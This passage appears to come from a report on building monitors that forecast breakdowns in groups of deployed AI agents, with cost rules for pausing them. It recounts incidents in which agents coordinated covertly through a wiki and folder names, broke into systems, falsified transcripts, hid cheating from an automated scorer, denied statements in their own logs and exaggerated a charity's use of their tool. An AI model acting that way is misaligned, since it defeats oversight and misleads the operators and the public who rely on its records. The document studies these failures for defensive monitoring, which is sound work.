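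That last error is especially bad for a monitor, because agents breaking rules together will often approve of one another's plans. Another reason for caution was that the investigators' readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the readers' reports but could not rule them out.

The AI readers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much for the investigators to check thoroughly. METR believes that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that nobody could have covered so much material by hand in the time available. The investigators knew that an attack had happened and roughly when. Someone reading the board on 9 July would have had about two days to make sense of the same messages without that knowledge.

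## Building and testing a monitor for deployed agents

The operator of the ten purchasing agents has to build a monitor before the first breakdown. The operator can get some guidance from research on people, but the conditions for forecasting differ between settings.

| | States | Online communities | Agent populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the text | Mostly journalists, sometimes leaders | The people who may quarrel | The agents, sometimes prompted by their owners |
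| How much an observer can read | News and speeches, and secret papers decades later | Public posts but not private messages | Everything inside one company, only public posts elsewhere |
| Who records the outcomes | Researchers, mainly from news reports | Moderators and paid readers, from the conversations themselves | Ledgers and databases inside a company, hardly anyone outside it |
| Past failures to learn from | Thousands of small outbreaks, few large wars | Thousands of quarrels | Thousands of failed tasks, many collapsed simulations, a handful of real cases |
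| How long the authors stay the same | Years | Months or years | Until the next model update |
| Whether being watched changes the text | Yes, leaders write for an audience | Somewhat, people edit drafts after a warning | Yes, in at least one case |

### Records and repeat runs

Agents are easier to monitor when one company runs them all, because software can store everything they do and write, as it did in the simulated towns of Akkil and colleagues. But complete logs are useful only if agents cannot alter them. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined from the Hugging Face attack. These changes were easy to notice, but an operator should still take spending figures from a source the agents cannot write to, such as the bank's list of payments.

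An operator can also rerun the group, and can create failures to learn from by giving test copies half the budget or a faulty list of suppliers. These deliberate failures may not resemble natural ones. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) presents a monitor for single agents that learns only from successful runs, which would suit an operator with no recorded breakdowns. It raises an alarm when an agent's outputs and tool use depart from their usual pattern. The monitor caught many of the failures that Dubey caused deliberately, such as endless repetition. On a small set of natural failures, its AUROC was between 0.31 and 0.42, which is worse than guessing.

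Outside a single company, even the date of a failure can be hard to establish. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. It has at least three entries on the German wiki episode of 2026. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates the episode to spring 2024, and *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates it to May 2023. *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) combines it with the attack on Hugging Face. An AI model wrote all three summaries. A forecast trained on these entries would count one episode three times, with two of the dates years too early.

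*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between agents under one organisation, agents on a shared platform with agreed rules, and agents on the open internet. If the purchasing agents start negotiating with suppliers' agents, another company will hold part of the evidence, and there may be failures that neither company can control alone.

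### Updates, copies and unreadable messages

The Task Force's model of political instability lost accuracy over years, but a monitor can lose accuracy overnight if an update replaces the language model behind all ten purchasing agents. Dubey calibrated a monitor on agents running one small model, Qwen 2.5, and tested it on agents running another, Llama 3.1, with the same tasks and tools. The monitor's AUROC was 0.527, close to chance, and it raised false alarms in 75 percent of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on healthy runs of the new model raised the AUROC to 0.885.

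Even when a monitor still ranks runs fairly well, its alarm threshold may no longer work. On the runs that Zhang and colleagues collected for AgentForesight, Dubey's monitor reached an AUROC of 0.745. With a threshold meant to allow 5 percent false alarms, it caught only 4.8 percent of the failures, about as many as flagging one run in twenty at random would have caught. An operator should therefore run the new agents on test copies first and reset the threshold before the agents handle real money.

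New instructions can change an agent's behavior as much as a new model can. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports a test of how readily a model would break into computer systems during a hacking exercise. Running the model with the software and instructions OpenAI uses for ChatGPT could reduce that tendency by a factor of more than 100.

Copies of one model also tend to fail together. In their earlier guidance, Reid and colleagues call this "monoculture collapse": agents built on similar models share weaknesses, so one unusual input can mislead all of them. This makes a large test less informative than it looks. If *n* groups run on the same model, and the outcomes of any two have correlation ρ, they tell the operator about as much about the failure rate as this many independent groups:

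$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

If the outcomes of 50 groups have a correlation of 0.2 with each other, they provide less information than five independent groups would. If an update makes all 50 break down in the same week, the operator has evidence about the effects of only that update.

Agents' messages may also be hard to recognise as messages. The agents in the Hugging Face attack wrote to one another in folder names, so a monitor that read only chats would have missed them. But looking for hidden messages everywhere can cause false alarms. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes the AI Village, where 27 agents share a group chat and work towards common goals. In one game, secret saboteurs had to slip references to eggs into a computer program. An agent running on DeepSeek wrongly decided that the uneven indentation in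 GPT-5's code spelled out a message in the letters E and G, and the group voted GPT-5 out.

Agents may also write differently when they expect their work to be read. The agents in the Hugging Face attack believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to hide their cheating from it. METR found that these agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people. Zhang and colleagues warn that agents trained on signals like those an auditor uses could learn to hide serious errors behind steps that look harmless. They recommend updating the auditor as the agents change and checking its verdicts against other records.

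### A test that shows what messages add

The following protocol would show whether the purchasing agents' messages improve a forecast of norm collapse.

1. Define the event from actions, before reading any messages. Here, six or more of the ten agents draw more than their share during the next seven days, according to the bank.
2. Log messages and actions together, using one clock. Record who sent each message, who read it, and which model version and instructions each agent had.
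3. Build a baseline forecast that ignores wording. It should use the number of messages, the number of overspends and other relevant actions, and the exact model and instructions.
4. Train a second forecast on the same information plus the text, using only earlier runs. Then fix both forecasts and their alarm thresholds.
5. Test both on later runs, and separately on a model that neither has seen. Compare runs at the same age, because long runs offer more chances for a false alarm.
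6. Set both forecasts to give the same number of false alarms. Report how many more breakdowns the one with text catches, and how much earlier it catches them.

The AI Village provides two more examples of messages that contradict the record. During the egg game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced in the group chat that it was a saboteur and then denied having said so. Another agent produced the timestamped log, but Sonnet kept denying it, and by the end of the day the group had lost confidence in its own records. In the second example, the agents offered the charity Heifer International a tool for checking eligibility for benefits, and the charity politely declined. The agents later told other people that the charity was using the tool to check more than 100 million people.

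Recording who read what is just as important. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that finding a shared message board does not explain how agents first came to use it. A log of posts alone would not answer that question.

The baselines in step 3 could be hard to beat. The German wiki had been almost unused for a decade, so a simple count of edits would have raised an alarm without anyone reading the text.

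The Hugging Face attack had an equally simple predictor. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its hacking test, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. An operator could have watched agents with unsolved tasks more closely before any of them wrote a message, although OpenAI found this pattern only afterwards.

For step 4, the operator may not need to label individual messages. *PrefixGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that learns from past runs labelled only as successes or failures, and then gives warnings during new runs.

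Agents' messages may be most useful when the monitor checks them against the agents' actions. Dubey wrote a simple program that used the figures an agent's tools had returned to recalculate the total the agent reported. The program caught 60 percent of failures and raised no false alarms in 63 successful runs, while the pattern-based monitor caught 54 percent of failures and raised false alarms in 17 percent of successful runs. In a later set of runs, the program caught 54 percent of failures, again with no false alarms. A similar program could compare what each purchasing agent says it spent with the ledger. It would catch false statements, but not a group that openly agreed to overspend.

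The test needs more breakdowns than most operators will ever see. If a monitor catches 80 of 100 breakdowns, its true recall is probably between 71 and 87 percent, which is precise enough to be useful. At a base rate of 1 percent, collecting 100 breakdowns would take 10,000 population-weeks. Copies of the group run under harsher conditions might break down one week in five, which would reduce this to 500 population-weeks. The operator could then recalculate precision for the real base rate. The harsher conditions might change what the agents write, so the monitor would still need a trial on the real group.

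### When a warning justifies a pause

The cost rule that Mueller and Rauh applied to wars also works for agents. Suppose pausing the purchasing agents for a day costs 5,000 dollars, a breakdown costs 200,000 dollars, and a pause halves the chance of one. If *p* is the risk of a breakdown without a pause, the expected saving is 0.5 × *p* × 200,000 dollars, or 100,000 × *p*. This exceeds 5,000 dollars when *p* is above 5 percent. In general, with *C* the cost of a pause, *e* the share of the risk it removes and *L* the loss from a breakdown, the operator should pause when

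$$p > \frac{C}{e\,L}$$

The threshold depends heavily on *e*, the share of the risk that a pause removes, which is hard to know in advance. If a pause removes only a tenth of the risk, perhaps because the agents resume the same dispute the next day, the threshold rises to 25 percent.

The table applies these costs to the original monitor from the start of the report, over 1,000 population-weeks with 10 expected breakdowns. The last row is for the same monitor, with pauses only when the risk is above 5 percent. It assumes that the monitor's scores follow bell curves of equal width in quiet weeks and breakdown weeks.

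| Rule | Pauses | Breakdowns it warns of | Cost of pauses | Expected saving | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never pause | 0 | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Pause every week | 1,000 | 10 | $5,000,000 | $1,000,000 | −$4,000,000 |
| Pause at every warning | 107 | 8 | $535,000 | $800,000 | $265,000 |
| Pause above 5% risk | about 39 | about 6 | $194,000 | $612,000 | $418,000 |

At these prices, a monitor is therefore worth having even if only 7 percent of its warnings are right. But 7 percent is an average, and the weakest warnings carry a breakdown risk of less than 2 percent, so pausing for them loses money. Ignoring them means missing about two more breakdowns but leaves the operator about 150,000 dollars better off.

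The rule works only if a score of 5 percent means a 5 percent risk. That may no longer hold after a model update, even if the monitor still ranks the most dangerous weeks highest. If the operator cannot recalibrate the monitor in time, a short human check before each pause would limit the damage from false alarms.

### Forecasts that change what happens

Once the operator acts on the warnings, the log no longer shows what would have happened without them. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies forecasts that influence the outcome they predict. A forecast can prevent the predicted event, as when drivers avoid a road after hearing that it will be busy. It can also cause it. If the purchasing agents read that the budget may run out, each might spend its share early.

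Suppose the operator pauses the group after all 107 warnings in the table. Without pauses, 8 of those warnings would have come before a breakdown. With pauses, only about 4 would. Measured precision falls from about 7 to 4 percent, and measured recall falls from 80 to 67 percent because the log now contains 6 breakdowns, 4 of them with a warning. The monitor is as good as before, but an operator who saw that only 4 percent of its warnings came before a breakdown might conclude that they no longer justified a pause.

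Retraining the monitor on this log can bring the breakdowns back. The new version underestimates the danger of the warning signs by about half, so it gives fewer warnings and the operator pauses less often.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, explain when repeated retraining settles down. Let ε measure how much the data change when the model's parameters change, γ how sharply the model's error curves upwards around its best setting, and β how strongly the data affect the direction of training. With suitable error measures, retraining converges if

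$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Each round then multiplies the distance from the final model by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is 0.5, at most about 3 percent of the distance remains after five rounds.

A model that has settled down can still be a poor one, because settling down only means that the data collected while using the model give no reason to change it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber. If every warning led to a permanent shutdown, for example, the operator would never find out which warnings had been false.

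Sometimes no forecast can come true. Suppose the risk this week is 8 percent without a pause and 4 percent with one, and the operator pauses whenever the forecast is above 5 percent. A forecast of 8 percent triggers a pause, which lowers the risk to 4 percent, but a forecast of 4 percent triggers no pause, so the risk stays at 8 percent. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe work from the 1950s in which Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that a correct public forecast must exist if the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast. The operator's rule doesn't meet that condition, because the risk drops abruptly from 8 to 4 percent once the forecast passes 5 percent.

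*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate prediction is always possible in a statistical sense, no matter how the forecasts influence events. It also shows that the resulting forecasts are often undesirable. The operator wants fewer breakdowns, so a forecast that prevents one is useful even if it looks wrong afterwards.

One remedy is to forecast the risk separately for each possible action. In the example, the monitor would report a risk of 8 percent without a pause and 4 percent with one. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows that such a forecast can be correct even when a single forecast cannot. The method works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the operator's action, so the agents must not see it. The operator can pause whenever a pause would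 lower the risk by more than 2.5 percentage points, which is the $5,000 cost of a pause divided by the $200,000 loss.

The operator could learn both numbers by ignoring some warnings at random, much as the ConvoWizard experiment compared people with and without warnings, but this would be slow. If the monitor catches 8 breakdowns in 1,000 weeks and the operator ignores one warning in ten, the operator would need about 12,500 weeks to see ten breakdowns follow an ignored warning. A faster method is to copy the group of agents at the moment of a warning, pause half of the copies and let the others continue in a test environment. The operator cannot copy suppliers and customers, so the results are only an estimate.

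### What laboratories, assessors and volunteers do now

OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack shows gaps in what the company monitored and in how it shared what it found. Before the attack, the company monitored many of its largest training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not the hacking tests in which the attack began. One team had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled the security incident on 5 July did not know about the board or why it mattered.

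OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is the most direct claim any laboratory has made about early warning in a real case, but it does not show that public messages would have been enough, because the monitor reads private reasoning. OpenAI had also used what it learned from the attack to improve detection of the same behaviour, and its post gives no false-alarm rate. METR did not check the claim, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards.

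OpenAI now requires this kind of monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. When the monitor raises one of its most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The agents in the Hugging Face attack posted an average of nearly 300 messages and files every half hour, so they could still have exchanged a lot of information under this rule. OpenAI eventually wants severe problems to trigger automatic shutdowns.

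OpenAI also monitors tone in people's ordinary chats with ChatGPT. When the tone worsens, another model checks whether ChatGPT did something wrong. OpenAI found that these conversations were about twice as likely to contain a breach of its rules for model behaviour. If 1 percent of all conversations contained a breach, only about 2 percent of those flagged by tone would. OpenAI therefore uses tone only to choose which conversations to examine more closely, which is also a sensible way to use angry messages between agents.

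Better records of failures would help anyone building a monitor. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company will investigate and disclose unintended behaviour. It came with six reports from the previous six months. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate or review the most serious ones.

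Volunteers have to work without internal logs. One of them, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, gave the published wiki posts to an AI agent and told it to search the internet for the same odd names and phrases. Axios reports that his group, Swarmchasers, has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a school chemistry class. Most finds are only a handful of posts, and many are unconfirmed. The volunteers usually can't tell which company ran the agents, so they can't ask it what the agents did next.
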